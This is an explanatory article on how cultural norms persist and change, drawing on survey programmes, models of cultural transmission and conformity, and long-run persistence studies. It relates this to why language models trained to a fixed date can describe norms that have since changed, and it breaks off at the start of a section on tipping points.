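# How cultural norms persist and change, and how AI models can keep their knowledge of them current

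## Norms, surveys and models trained up to a fixed date

Cultural norms are shared, mostly unwritten rules about which behaviour is acceptable in a given situation and group. Some last for centuries, while others change within a few years. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn about norms from text that their developers gathered up to a fixed date. People keep asking these models for advice long after that date, so a model's description of a norm can be out of date even if it was once correct.

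Many employers used to regard working from home as unprofessional or less productive, but since the COVID-19 pandemic it has become ordinary in many industries. In *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*, Stanczak, Meade and colleagues (2025) warn that a model trained mostly on pre-pandemic text could repeat the old view. An employee who asked such a model about requesting two days a week at home might be told that the request would look bad. This example is hypothetical, but tests on real survey questions show the same problem. Canadians' attitudes to abortion shifted markedly between 1999 and 2022, yet Saha, Khurana and colleagues (2026), in *ChronoCulture*, got similar predictions for both years from Meta's Llama-3.3-70B model.

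### Norms, values and customs

Norms are about how to act in particular situations, such as what to wear to a funeral or whether to answer the boss's email on a Sunday. Values are broader. Stanczak and colleagues describe them as the ideals and goals that people strive for. *Culturally Aware and Adapted NLP* (Liu, Gurevych and Korhonen, 2024) adds, following the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, that people rank their values by importance. Two societies may both prize family and independence and still disagree about whether a grown son should live with his parents, because they rank the two differently. A value can also last longer than the norms that express it. An office that prizes diligence may have required people to be at their desks in 2015 and may require quick replies now.

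A custom is a regular practice of a group, such as carrying an umbrella in the rain. Customs and social norms can look identical from outside, but the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, in *The Grammar of Society* (2006) and *Norms in the Wild* (2017), distinguishes them by people's reasons for conforming. People follow a custom because it meets their own needs, and each of them would continue if the others stopped. On Bicchieri's account, a social norm exists in a group when enough people prefer to follow a rule provided that they expect most others to follow it and believe most others think it ought to be followed.

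This definition deliberately leaves out what people privately approve of. Imagine an office where most of the staff see nothing wrong with working from home, but each of them believes the others disapprove, so everyone comes in. Someone who counted heads would conclude that the old norm was in full force, while someone who polled the staff anonymously would conclude that it had gone. The norm persists because the staff are mistaken about what their colleagues think. So there are three things to measure, which can change at different times and speeds: what people do, what they approve of, and what they believe others approve of.

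### How surveys track norms over time

Evidence about private approval is by far the easiest of the three to find, because large surveys have collected it for decades. Researchers who test language models on cultural change rely mainly on two survey programmes.

The World Values Survey began in 1981 and has since collected data in more than 120 countries. National teams repeat the survey every few years in rounds called waves, keeping many of the same questions. Respondents rate acts such as abortion on a ten-point scale from never to always justifiable, rate their national pride, and pick up to five qualities that children should learn at home. Each wave draws a new sample from the population, so the survey can show that a country's average view has changed but can't track changes in any one person's views.

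Research bodies in Australia, Germany, Great Britain and the United States founded the International Social Survey Programme (ISSP) in 1984. By the ISSP's own count, over a million people have taken part. The programme runs a survey on one topic each year and returns to most topics about once a decade. For example, it asked about family and gender roles in 1988, 1994, 2002, 2012 and 2022.

Both programmes produce response distributions, which show the share of a population that chooses each answer to a question. In France in 2010, 16.5% of people strongly agreed that their society worried too much about the environment and too little about prices and jobs, and another 30.0% agreed. By 2020 those shares had fallen to 3.0% and 14.4%. Analysts usually adjust such figures so that answers from groups underrepresented in the sample count for more. Even after this adjustment, small changes mean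 little because they can arise by chance. With 1,000 respondents, about the smallest national sample in the World Values Survey's seventh wave, chance alone can shift a share near 50% by about three percentage points in either direction, and the gap between two such samples by more than four.

Comparison over time also depends on repeating the same questions. The ISSP counts a survey as a repeat of an earlier one only if two-thirds of its questions come from previous questionnaires on that topic. The World Values Survey's list of children's qualities had ten entries in Waves 4 to 6 and eleven in Wave 7. Respondents may choose only five, so an extra option can reduce how often the others are chosen even if nobody's values have changed.

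Surveys by the International Social Survey Programme (ISSP) also take years to produce. According to *Module Development*, a guide from GESIS, the German institute that archives the ISSP's data, delegates choose a survey's topic three years before fieldwork. National teams must deliver their data by 1 September of the year after collection. A first release, usually covering 20 to 25 countries, follows about six months later, and the final release comes out that summer. No central fund pays for this work, so some countries have to apply for grants every year and occasionally miss a survey.

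The World Values Survey follows a looser schedule. According to its announcement *WVS-7 New Data Release* (2020), interviews for the first release of Wave 7 ran from mid-2017 to early 2020, and the data became available to download on 20 July 2020, when the oldest answers were about three years old. The survey kept adding countries until a final update in April 2024, which included India's 2023 survey and Uzbekistan's 2022 survey, according to the European Values Study's *new dataset versions*.

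Wave 8 of the World Values Survey was still unreleased when Saha and colleagues published in October 2026. It launched in January 2024, starting with Canada and Thailand, with fieldwork planned through 2026 in more than 80 countries (World Values Survey, 2025). National teams raise their own money and may publish their results before the public release. The Greek research organisation diaNEOsis has already published Greece's 2025 survey, which found more interest in politics than the previous wave. For most countries, though, the newest answers in the public international file date from 2017 to 2022, making them four to nine years old at the end of 2026.

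The table sets these dates beside the ISSP's, which come from ISSP's *Modules by year* and, for the two latest releases, ISSP's *News Archive*.

| Survey round | Year of the round | First public data | Final release |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey, Wave 7 | 2017–2022 | July 2020 | April 2024 |
| World Values Survey, Wave 8 | 2024–2026 (planned) | none by October 2026 | no date |
| ISSP, National Identity and Citizenship | 2023 | early 2026 | same release |
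| ISSP, Digital Societies | 2024 | by November 2026 | same release |
| ISSP, Work Orientations | 2025 | spring 2027 (expected) | summer 2027 (expected) |
| ISSP, Role of Government | 2026 | spring 2028 (expected) | summer 2028 (expected) |

The Work Orientations row is relevant to the opening example. The ISSP last ran that topic in 2015. Any data from the new round on how the pandemic changed people's attitudes to work will reach the public seven years after the pandemic began.

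Even a new survey captures only part of a culture. Surveys mostly record respondents' own attitudes, with some questions about behaviour. They seldom ask what respondents think their neighbours approve of, which on Bicchieri's account is what sustains a norm. Saha and colleagues point out that their survey data leave out everyday customs and that national figures can hide differences between groups within a country. AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) make a more fundamental objection in *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens*. They argue that anthropologists study culture as something people enact and dispute in particular settings, which a table of average attitudes oversimplifies. They concede that surveys remain popular because they allow comparison across many populations. Surveys are also the only source of answers to the same question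 from the same country twenty years apart.

### What a model takes from text

A language model learns norms from its training text rather than from a list of rules. Developers collect an enormous body of text, and the model repeatedly predicts the next word, or piece of a word. After each prediction, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the word that came next more likely. If thousands of pages mention that visitors to a Japanese home take off their shoes, the model becomes more likely to complete similar sentences that way. It can then answer a question about visiting Japan, although no single entry in it contains the rule.

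A model has no separate entry for a rule that can be updated when the rule changes. A novel from 1995, an etiquette guide from 2012 and a forum thread from 2021 all adjust the same weights during training, often with nothing in the text to mark its date. Where older writing is plentiful, it can outweigh newer writing. Stanczak and colleagues note that models mostly reflect Western values because their training text is mostly Western. In a later stage of training, human raters choose between pairs of answers, and developers adjust the model towards the preferred ones. Those choices reflect the raters' own sense of what was acceptable in the year they did the rating.

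A model's training cutoff is the date after which no text entered its training data. If the cutoff is December 2019, the data contains nothing about offices emptying the following spring. A model with a recent cutoff can still give outdated answers. In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) found that when they named a country but no year, the answers of four 2026 models best matched surveys that were on average 4.5 to 7 years older than that country's latest one.

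A model can also use text supplied with a question, such as a survey table pasted in by the user or web search results added by the software around the model. This text does not change the model's weights, and a new conversation starts without it unless someone supplies it again. The same model may therefore describe remote work as frowned upon when it answers from its weights alone and as normal when it is given a recent article. Tests need to distinguish between these cases. Saha and colleagues gave their models only a country, a year, a question and its answer options, so their results concern the knowledge stored in the weights.

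### Knowing a norm and acting on it

A model's cultural knowledge is what it can correctly say about a society's norms, values and customs. It is distinct from the values the model acts on, since a model can describe a society's values correctly without acting on them, or act on them without being able to describe them correctly.

Sometimes a model fails to apply information it has learned. Stanczak and colleagues imagine a model that recommends an evening at a bar in a region that prohibits alcohol. The same model might well have described the prohibition if asked directly. Liu and colleagues report a general weakness of testing models with direct questions, which is that the answers do not always match the models' behaviour in ordinary conversation.

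In other cases, a model would be wrong to act on the norm. The share of Bangladeshi respondents who called army rule a "very bad" way of governing their country fell from 70.1% in 1996 to 38.9% by 2018. A model with up-to-date knowledge should be able to report that change, but no survey can settle whether the model should itself become more favourable to military government. Moral philosophers separate descriptive morality, the code a society accepts, from normative morality, the code it ought to accept, and Liu and colleagues find that research on language technology often overlooks the difference. An update that teaches a model what people now think may also shift how the model behaves, so anyone who makes one has to check both the model's knowledge and its behaviour.

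### Updating a model

Continual learning means repeatedly updating a model as the world changes, without starting over. Training a large model from scratch is slow and expensive, so developers have good reason to train the existing weights further on newer text. A related technique, model editing, changes selected weights to replace a single piece of knowledge, such as the name of a country's president. The aim of both is to add new knowledge while keeping the rest of the model's knowledge intact.

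The difficult part of updating a model is keeping the rest of its knowledge. Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier knowledge when a model is trained on new material. A model uses the same weights for many purposes, and training on new text adjusts them to predict that text better, even if they then predict older text worse. The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described the effect in 1989, in a small network that had learned to add one to a digit and lost most of that ability while learning to add two. Training on a batch of recent articles about American offices could disturb what a model knows about Japanese ones. It could also erase the older American norm, which the model would need to answer a question about working life in 1999.

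Stanczak and colleagues observe that model editing and continual learning have been "extensively explored for updating factual knowledge", while their use for changing norms and values "remains underexplored". They add that even factual updates remain hard. Factual updates are easier to test, however. When a new president takes office, the old answer becomes wrong on a known day, and a researcher can check the updated model against one correct name. Acceptance of remote work has no comparable date because it spread at different speeds through different industries and countries, and some people still reject it. To check a model's answer about it, a researcher would need a response distribution that may take another two years to appear.

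## How norms are passed on, and why some last for centuries

Old text misleads a language model only about norms that have changed since it was written. Much of a 1950 guide to table manners is still correct. How long a norm lasts depends partly on whom people learn it from, and geneticists, anthropologists and economists have modeled that learning mathematically since the 1970s.

### Parents, other elders and peers

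Children can learn a norm from anyone, although they inherit genes only from their parents. Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman, geneticists at Stanford, published the first mathematical models of cultural transmission in 1973. *Half a century of quantitative cultural evolution* (Fogarty, Kandler and colleagues, 2024) recounts that the two were reacting to public claims that genes determine intelligence. Their models let them ask how much of the resemblance within a family could come from learning rather than genes.

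Norms pass from parents to children (vertical transmission), from unrelated elders such as teachers to younger people (oblique transmission), and between peers (horizontal transmission). Parents mostly teach what they learned a generation ago, which slows change, and grandparents can slow it further. A community's elders also keep a tradition going when they all teach the same thing. A single teacher or celebrity with many young followers can change a norm quickly, and an AI assistant that millions of people consult could have a similar reach.

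*Cultural transmission of attitudes and behaviours from parents, peers and grandparents* (Tamariz, Walker and colleagues, 2026) compares these routes in a modern population. The study surveyed 1,905 students at the University of Western Australia between 2020 and 2023, and the students passed the same questionnaire to their families and friends. About 4,000 parents, grandparents and friends filled it in. The table shows how closely students' answers tracked those of their parents and friends, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

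| Topic | Correlation with parents | Correlation with friends |
|---|---|---|
| Religiosity | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Politics | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Environmentalism | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Health habits | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| Screen use | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Social life | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Music | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Reading | 0.08 | 0.11 |

In 1982, Cavalli-Sforza and colleagues published a similar survey of American students. The correlations between parents and children were 0.57 for religion and 0.32 for politics, almost the same as in Australia forty years later.

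Parents and friends often belong to the same religious or political circle, so a student's correlation with one group may partly reflect the influence of the other. Tamariz and colleagues therefore estimated the two influences together, using the 582 students for whom at least one parent and one friend had replied. Parents still counted about twice as much as friends for religiosity (standardised coefficients of 0.52 and 0.27), but the two counted equally for politics. The influences added up for environmentalism, where 71% of students were above average when both their parents and their friends were, compared with 38% when neither were.

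These figures can't prove that the students learned their views from the people they resemble. Friends choose each other partly because they already agree, and parents pass on genes as well as opinions. A high correlation also doesn't guarantee that a norm will last. Suppose every child in a country grew up slightly less religious than their parents. The most devout parents would still have the most devout children, so the correlation would stay high, but the national average would fall as younger generations replaced older ones.

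### Conformity

Suppose that 60% of people greet each other with a handshake and 40% with a bow. If each newcomer copies one person at random, about 60% of newcomers will shake hands and the shares will stay where they are. The anthropologist Robert Boyd and the human ecologist Peter Richerson modelled a stronger tendency in *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985). Their conformist learners adopt the majority practice more often than its share alone would lead them to. The rule is:

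p′ = p + D p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

Here p is the share of people who follow a practice now, p′ is the share after the next round of learning, and D, between 0 and 1, is the strength of conformity.

*Model 5*, part of a tutorial on simulating cultural evolution, explains the simple set-up behind the formula. Each learner observes three people picked at random, because three is the smallest group that always has a majority. If all three shake hands, so does the learner. If two do, random copying would give a two-in-three chance of a handshake, and conformity raises it by D/3. If only one does, conformity lowers the chance from one in three by the same D/3. Weighting each case by how often it occurs gives the formula.

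With p = 0.60 and D = 0.3, p(1 − p) is 0.24 and 2p − 1 is 0.20. Multiplying these by D gives 0.0144, so the share of people who shake hands rises to about 0.614. The share who bow falls by the same amount, to about 0.386, because with p = 0.40, p(1 − p) is still 0.24 but 2p − 1 is −0.20. The gap widens with each round, even though nobody has found handshakes better than bowing. Handshakes reach 83% after ten rounds and pass 99% after 21.

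Even very weak conformity eventually spreads the most common practice to the whole population, as *Decoding the Dynamics of Cultural Change* shows with a slightly different formula. Real people may respond more sharply to a majority than Boyd and Richerson's model assumes. *Conformity in mate choice* points out that learners in the model see only three people, so they often misjudge which practice is in the majority. In experiments, people have been surprisingly good at detecting a narrow majority.

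Conformity helps explain why an established norm resists change, but it can't be the only influence. If it were, no new norm would spread, because every new norm starts with a minority. Minority religions and languages also wouldn't have survived for generations inside much larger societies. Later research looks for the tipping points at which a small group can overturn a convention.

### Why minority cultures survive

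Boyd and Richerson's learners pick up their practices from whoever is around. *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and the Dynamics of Preferences* (Bisin and Verdier, 2001) adds parents who decide how hard to teach their own trait. Bisin and Verdier assume that parents care about their children but judge the children's lives by their own tastes, a bias they call imperfect empathy. A devout father may know that his secular daughter enjoys her free Sundays and still count them as a loss to her.

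In their model, a child learns the parent's trait at home with probability d. If that fails, the child copies a random member of society, who has the same trait with probability q, its share of the population. The chance that the child ends up like the parent is therefore:

P = d + (1 − d)q

Teaching makes a difference only to children who would otherwise have picked up another trait outside the home, and their share is 1 − q. Parents in a 95% majority gain little from teaching, because their children will almost certainly absorb the trait anyway. Parents in a 5% minority can't count on that, so they have much more reason to teach. Bisin and Verdier call this cultural substitution, because either the family or the wider society can pass on the trait.

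A trait's share, q, then changes at the rate q(1 − q)(d₁ − d₂), where d₁ is the teaching success of parents who have the trait and d₂ that of parents who have the rival one. The trait spreads whenever the parents who have it teach more successfully than the others. As an invented example, suppose each group's d equals half the share of society that does not have its trait. In a 20% minority, d is 0.4 and 52% of children keep their parents' trait. In the 80% majority, d is only 0.1, but 82% of children keep theirs because most of them pick it up from the rest of society. The minority loses nearly half of its children to the majority but still grows to 24.8% of the next generation, because 18% of the majority's children, a much larger group, adopt the minority trait.

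With these numbers, the two groups converge on equal shares. If parents in one group cared only a third as much about passing on their trait, that group would still persist, but at 25%. Conformity slows a minority's growth but doesn't necessarily stop it. If the children who don't learn their trait at home follow Boyd and Richerson's rule with D = 0.3, rather than copying at random, the 20% minority reaches 22.4%.

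The result depends on minority parents putting more effort into teaching their children. Where parents need the support of a local school or congregation to teach well, the larger group would have the advantage, and the smaller one could die out. But marriage can also help minorities persist. In Bisin and Verdier's earlier model, *Beyond the Melting Pot* (2000), members of small groups search harder for spouses from their own group, which makes it easier to raise children in its traditions. Economists have since extended the approach to racial and oppositional identities and to polarisation, as Bisin and Verdier (2026) describe in *Economic Models of Identity Formation and Cultural Transmission*.

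### Norms that last without conviction

Some norms survive even though hardly anyone wants them, unlike the traits in Bisin and Verdier's model, which parents want to preserve. In a hypothetical village, each family spends two months' income on a wedding feast for all its neighbours. A family that skips the feast saves the money but loses standing. That loss is as bad as losing five months' income if every other family still holds feasts, and it shrinks in proportion to the share of families that do.

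No family gains by stopping alone, since it would give up the equivalent of five months' income to save two. If all the families stopped together, each would save two months' income and lose nothing. Everyone holding feasts and no one holding them are both what game theorists call equilibria, because a family that changes its behavior alone ends up worse off. A family gains by skipping its feast only once fewer than 40% of the others still hold one. Until then the feasts continue, even if everyone privately thinks they are a waste.

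The villagers may know that their neighbours dislike the feasts and still have to hold them, because they need others to stop at the same time. Driving on the right is the same kind of equilibrium, though few people resent it. The office norm was different because each worker wrongly believed that colleagues disapproved of working from home, so an honest conversation might have been enough to end it.

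The village example assumes that neighbours will look down on a family that skips the feast. But people who express disapproval may lose a friend or a customer. If people only copied whoever was doing best, they would learn to keep quiet, and nobody would enforce the norm. *Why People Punish Defectors* (Henrich and Boyd, 2001) models people who copy the successful but also have a slight tendency to copy whatever is common. Even a weak tendency can be enough to keep people punishing others when doing so harms themselves.

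### When tradition is worth following

Following a custom without knowing the reason for it can be sensible. Cooks in many parts of Latin America traditionally boil dried maize with limestone or ash before mashing it into dough. This prevents pellagra, a disease caused by niacin deficiency, by helping the body absorb the niacin in maize, but the people who developed the method did not know that. Giuliano and Nunn (2021), in *Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change*, use this example to show how people can get a good answer from tradition without working it out themselves. They argue that this works only while conditions resemble those in which the tradition developed.

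In their model, each generation chooses between two actions, only one of which suits the current environment. The right action earns a benefit β and the wrong one loses the same amount. Between generations, a shock occurs with probability Δ, after which either action is equally likely to be the right one. Traditionalists copy a random member of the previous generation, which is free. Everyone else gives up an amount κ, smaller than β, to find out which action is right.

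Copying works well when many of the people being copied have checked for themselves. If everyone copied, nobody would notice a shock, and tradition would be no better than a guess. The share of traditionalists therefore settles at the level where both strategies pay equally well:

x* = (κ − Δβ) / (κ(1 − Δ))

If β is 1 and κ is 0.5, 89% of people follow tradition when each generation has a 10% chance of a shock. That share falls to 57% when the chance is 30%, and to zero when it is 50% or more. Societies with fewer traditionalists adopt the right action faster after a shock.

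To test this, Giuliano and Nunn needed to measure a kind of instability that people could not have caused, and they chose variation in the climate before 1900. They divided the years 500 to 1900 into seventy 20-year generations and used temperatures reconstructed from tree rings, ice cores, corals and similar evidence to calculate how much the average temperature in each part of the world varied from one generation to the next. They then matched those places to the homelands of about 1,300 ethnic groups, and used the languages people speak now to estimate how much variation the ancestors of each country's population had lived through.

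Across 74 countries, Giuliano and Nunn found that people valued tradition less where their ancestors' climate had been less stable. They measured this with a World Values Survey question that asks people how much they resemble someone who considers it important to follow family and religious customs. An increase of one standard deviation in instability went with a drop of 0.20 points on the six-point scale, or 36% of a standard deviation. When they compared ethnic groups within the same country, the effect was much smaller, about 5% of a standard deviation.

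They also looked at behaviour. In the country with the most stable ancestral climate, each extra percentage point of women's participation in the labour force in 1970 predicted an extra 0.66 of a point in 2012. In the country with the least stable ancestral climate, the 1970 rate did not predict the 2012 rate. Polygamy and cousin marriage also persisted less where climates had varied more.

Giuliano and Nunn also compared children of immigrants to the United States who lived in the same city but whose parents came from different countries. Among married women, a one-standard-deviation increase in the climatic instability of their mothers' home country was associated with a 4.4-percentage-point lower share who had married within their group, against an average of 32%. Descendants of immigrants from less stable climates were also less likely to speak their ancestral language at home. The same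 pattern appeared among Indigenous people in the United States and Canada, for whom Giuliano and Nunn could use much finer tree-ring records to separate changes between generations from year-to-year variation.

Other economists have disputed part of this evidence. In *Understanding cultural persistence and change*, a replication, Bertoli, Clerc and colleagues (2026) found that the article's descriptions of its analyses of individual people often did not match the code that produced them. In the 2024 version, they report that most of the corrected estimates were smaller and no longer statistically significant. Giuliano and Nunn published a correction to the article that fixed some imprecise wording and omissions. In *A Note on "Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change"* (2024), they defended their choice of samples and reran the tables under each alternative, arguing that their conclusions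 held.

The dispute matters because data on individuals allowed Giuliano and Nunn to compare people living in the same country or city. In comparisons between whole countries, it is harder to separate the effect of climate from the effects of other differences. Countries far from the equator, for example, tend to have more variable climates and also tend to be richer. Giuliano and Nunn adjusted for latitude and income, but such adjustments can't account for every difference between countries.

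### Tracing norms across centuries

Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn (2013), in *On the Origins of Gender Roles*, tested an old idea that plough farming could create gender norms that outlast the farms. Ploughing takes more upper-body strength than working with a hoe, so in societies that used the plough, men did more of the fieldwork and women more of the work at home. The researchers found that descendants of plough-using societies hold less equal views about gender today, and that fewer of the women work outside the home, run businesses or take part in politics.

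Alesina and colleagues also addressed the possibility that societies with unequal norms were more inclined to adopt the plough. They used differences in soil and climate that made some regions better suited to crops that benefit greatly from ploughing, because people's views about women could not have caused those differences. They found the same pattern when they compared countries, districts within a country, and ethnic groups within a district. It appeared even among children of immigrants who had all grown up in the same country, which suggests that families brought the norm with them.

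*Persecution Perpetuated* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2012) traces antisemitism in German towns over nearly 600 years. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's population between 1348 and 1350, and many people blamed the Jews. Some German towns massacred their Jewish residents, while others left them alone. Voigtländer and Voth treated a massacre as a sign of local hatred and looked at the same towns in the twentieth century. Towns with medieval massacres saw more violence against Jews in the 1920s and gave the Nazi Party more votes. After 1933, they deported more of their Jewish residents, and their inhabitants wrote more letters to *Der Stürmer*, an antisemitic Nazi newspaper. The link was weaker in cities with a lot of trade or immigration, which fits Giuliano and Nunn's argument that traditions weaken where conditions keep changing.

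The economist Morgan Kelly has challenged the statistics behind this field. Researchers usually judge such a link by its t statistic, the size of the estimated effect divided by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty. A t statistic above 3.3 should arise by chance about once in a thousand tries. Kelly's slides, *Understanding persistence* (2020), report that 14 of 25 prominent studies have t statistics above 3.3, and that six have values above 5.1, which should arise by chance less than once in a million tries.

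Kelly suspects that geography produces many of these figures. Two things that both become more common from north to south will correlate across a country's towns, even if they are unrelated. Neighbouring towns also resemble each other, so 300 of them may provide no more independent evidence than 30 scattered ones. Treating them as 300 separate cases makes the result look far too certain. In *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019), Kelly generated pairs of unrelated random patterns on a map, and the usual methods still showed strong links between them.

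Kelly's *Understanding Persistence* applied three basic checks for such trends to the 25 studies. The effects typically shrank by more than half, and most of the well-known results were no longer statistically significant. Conley and Kelly (2024) have since developed a new regression method for this kind of data.

The plough study's design addresses some of this criticism. Comparing ethnic groups within one district removes trends that run across a whole country, and comparing immigrants' children removes differences between the places where people live now. But the parents' home countries can still resemble their neighbours, and plough-using societies tended to cluster together. Using soil and climate to predict who adopted the plough does not remove this problem, because they also vary gradually from place to place. Kelly's checks leave the evidence that old gender roles or hatreds survived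 for centuries much weaker than the original t statistics suggested, though they do not prove that these norms faded away.

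## How norms change, and how fast

Parents can pass a norm on faithfully while the people around them abandon it. A population's average view changes through cohort replacement, in which older people die and younger people with different views reach adulthood, and through within-person change, in which people change their minds. Either process can raise a national percentage from 40 to 50, but cohort replacement is gradual, and only within-person change can produce a sudden shift.

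### One generation replacing another

Suppose that 1.5% of a country's adults die each year and the same number of young people turn 18. Among the newcomers, 70% approve of unmarried couples living together. Among those who die, 30% did. The yearly change in approval is the share of adults who are new, multiplied by the gap between the two groups:

0.015 × (0.70 − 0.30) = 0.006

Approval rises by 0.6 percentage points a year, or about 12 points in 20 years, even though nobody changes their mind. If the gap stays the same, the rise continues for about 67 years, until the last of the older adults has died.

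The same formula gives the maximum rate at which population turnover alone can raise approval. If every newcomer approved and nobody who died had approved, approval would rise by 1.5 points a year. Leaving aside migration, a faster rise means that some people changed their minds.

Most attitudes move far more slowly than that. Rosenfeld (2017), in *Moving a Mountain*, calculated rates of change for 483 attitudes in the General Social Survey, which has polled American adults since 1972. The median attitude moved by 0.24 points a year, and 95% moved by less than 0.97. If 1.5% of a population is replaced each year, a gap of only 16 points between the newcomers and those who die would produce the median rate. Cohort replacement could therefore account for most of the movement in American opinion, although this arithmetic doesn't prove that it does.

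The political scientist Ronald Inglehart, who led the World Values Survey for many years, gave the best-known explanation of why generations differ. In *The Silent Revolution* (1977), he argued that people most value whatever was scarce when they were young, and largely keep the values they formed before adulthood. People who grew up with hunger or war give priority to order and a stable economy, while those who grew up secure take these for granted and care more about free speech and self-expression. When a country becomes rich and peaceful, its values therefore change decades later, as people with secure childhoods replace their elders.

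Inglehart followed the same birth cohorts through repeated surveys in Western Europe from 1970 onwards, and found little sign that the younger cohorts adopted their elders' priorities as they got older. Researchers have to follow cohorts in this way to test a rival explanation, that young people in every period care about self-expression and then grow out of it. If that were so, the young replacing the old would change nothing.

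### Do adults change their minds?

Inglehart assumes that adults' values mostly stay the same. Testing this directly requires panel data, which come from repeated interviews with the same people. The General Social Survey ran three such panels between 2006 and 2014, interviewing each person three times at two-year intervals. In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, Kiley and Vaisey (2020) used these panels to compare two accounts of what happens when someone's answer changes.

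Imagine a woman who says in 2008 that most people can be trusted and in 2010 that they can't. She may have changed her mind for good, in which case her 2010 answer is the better guide to what she will say in 2012. Or she may have a settled view and have answered differently on one occasion because of a bad week or a misread question. Then her two earlier answers are equally good guides. Kiley and Vaisey estimated how much weight each earlier answer deserves:

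E(y₃) = α + φβy₂ + (1 − φ)βy₁

Here y₁ and y₂ are a person's first two answers, and E(y₃) is the best prediction of the third. The constant α sets the general level, and β measures how well the earlier answers predict the third. The key parameter is φ, the weight on the more recent answer. It is 0.5 if views are settled and rises towards 1 if people make lasting changes.

One of the questions was whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion if she became pregnant through rape. Of the 2,259 people who answered it all three times, 257 gave a different answer the second time. If all of those changes had been temporary, about half of the 257 (129 people) should have given the new answer again in the third interview, but 147 did. The difference is evidence of a lasting change in about 18 people, less than 1% of the sample. φ for this question was 0.62, higher than for three-quarters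 of the others.

Of 183 questions and scales, 75 showed no lasting change. For most of the rest, Kiley and Vaisey estimated that under 1% of people changed their minds for good, and the share did not exceed 5% for any question. Some of the change was concentrated among the young, as Inglehart would have expected. On whether people can be trusted, there was no evidence of lasting change after the age of 30.

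A second statistical method gave a similar result. In *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, Vaisey and Kiley (2021) analysed each panel separately, which gave 536 combinations of question and panel. A model of settled views fitted better in 71% of them and a model of lasting change in 16%, while in the rest neither was clearly better. Only three questions showed evidence of lasting change in every panel: whether people read a newspaper, whether they go to bars and whether they keep a gun at home. The gun question is a useful check on the method because people who buy a gun usually keep it in the house.

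But these results leave more room for within-person change than they seem to. If 1% of people change their minds every two years and all of them move in the same direction, the average shifts by half a percentage point a year, which is twice the median rate that Rosenfeld found. The 2020 method is also poor at detecting a change that everyone makes together, because α absorbs it. Four years is also a short time to look for change. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) draws on six longer-running panels and argues that people remain open to lasting change after their early years, particularly around major life transitions. A later analysis of 609 questions from seven surveys in five countries, *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, partly reconciles the two sides by finding that within-person change is common but generally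 small.

### Same-sex marriage, an exception

Views on gay rights don't fit the settled account well. In Kiley and Vaisey's test, answers to all six of the General Social Survey's questions on the subject showed lasting change. Support for same-sex marriage rose from 11.6% in 1988 to 59.2% in 2016, at an average rate that Rosenfeld puts at 1.76 percentage points a year. That is faster than deaths and new adults alone could change opinion in the invented country, even if everyone who died opposed same-sex marriage and everyone who turned 18 supported it.

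Polls that separate the generations show that older people changed their views too. Among Americans born between 1928 and 1945, support rose from 17% in 2003 to 31% in 2013, according to The Society Pages, a sociology website. New members can't explain the rise, because everyone in that generation was born by 1945. *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes* (Kranjac and Wagmiller, 2021) found that individual change contributed more than population turnover to the shift in views of same-sex relationships between 2002 and 2018.

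Rosenfeld emphasises two reasons why so many people reconsidered this question and so few reconsidered others. The first is that many gay men and lesbians came out in the 1990s, and the share of Americans who knew that they had a gay friend rose sharply. In a 2013 Pew poll, about a third of the people who said they had changed their minds gave knowing someone gay as the reason. The second is a change among political leaders. Bill Clinton made promises on gay rights in his 1992 presidential campaign, and the share of Americans who called gay sex "always wrong" fell from 77.4% in 1991 to 66.1% in 1993. Cohort replacement could explain at most three of those eleven points. The timing fits the campaign, but other things happened in those two years, so it is only weak evidence that the campaign caused the drop.

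Support for legalising marijuana was also climbing, but Kiley and Vaisey found much weaker signs that individuals had lastingly changed their minds about it, and they attribute most of the recent rise to cohort replacement. Two norms can move in the same direction over the same years through different processes. The difference matters for prediction, because cohort replacement continues at a steady pace for as long as the generations differ, while a shift caused by people changing their minds can stop or reverse.

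### Misjudged majorities

Behaviour can shift abruptly even when private opinion hasn't moved. In *Misperceived Social Norms*, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) found a real case in Saudi Arabia that resembles our invented office, where everyone wrongly believes that colleagues disapprove of working from home. In 2017, fewer than 15% of women and girls over 15 there took part in the labour market, and by custom a woman needed the approval of a male guardian, usually her husband or father, before taking a job. The study sampled 500 married men in Riyadh. These figures come from J-PAL's *The Effects of Misperceptions of Social Norms on Female Labor Force Participation*.

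The great majority of the men privately supported women working outside the home, but they substantially underestimated how many other men did too. The researchers told a randomly chosen part of the group the true figure. These men were more willing than the others to sign their wives up for a job-matching service, at some cost to themselves. Four months later, their wives were more likely to have applied and interviewed for jobs outside the home. In a separate experiment with a local company, women who learned the level of support were more likely to switch from a job at home to a better-paid one outside it.

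Because the researchers chose at random whom to inform, the new information must have caused the difference. It is less clear how far the finding extends. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* asked male and female students at King Saud University the same questions and largely reproduced the underestimate. But answers to three more questions, about how a woman's job affects her family, showed a markedly different pattern. People can misjudge their neighbours' views on one aspect of a norm but not on another that seems closely related.

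A survey of private attitudes in Riyadh would have been misleading, because it would have shown that most men accepted working wives but not that few wives worked or that most husbands expected others to disapprove. When people learn that others share their view, practice can change within months, even though their answers to such a survey hardly change.

### Tipping points

Correcting a mistake isn't enough to change a norm when people really do need others to change first, as in the village whose families all dislike their expensive wedding feasts. The old norm holds until the share of people who have dropped it reaches a tipping point, and then it collapses.

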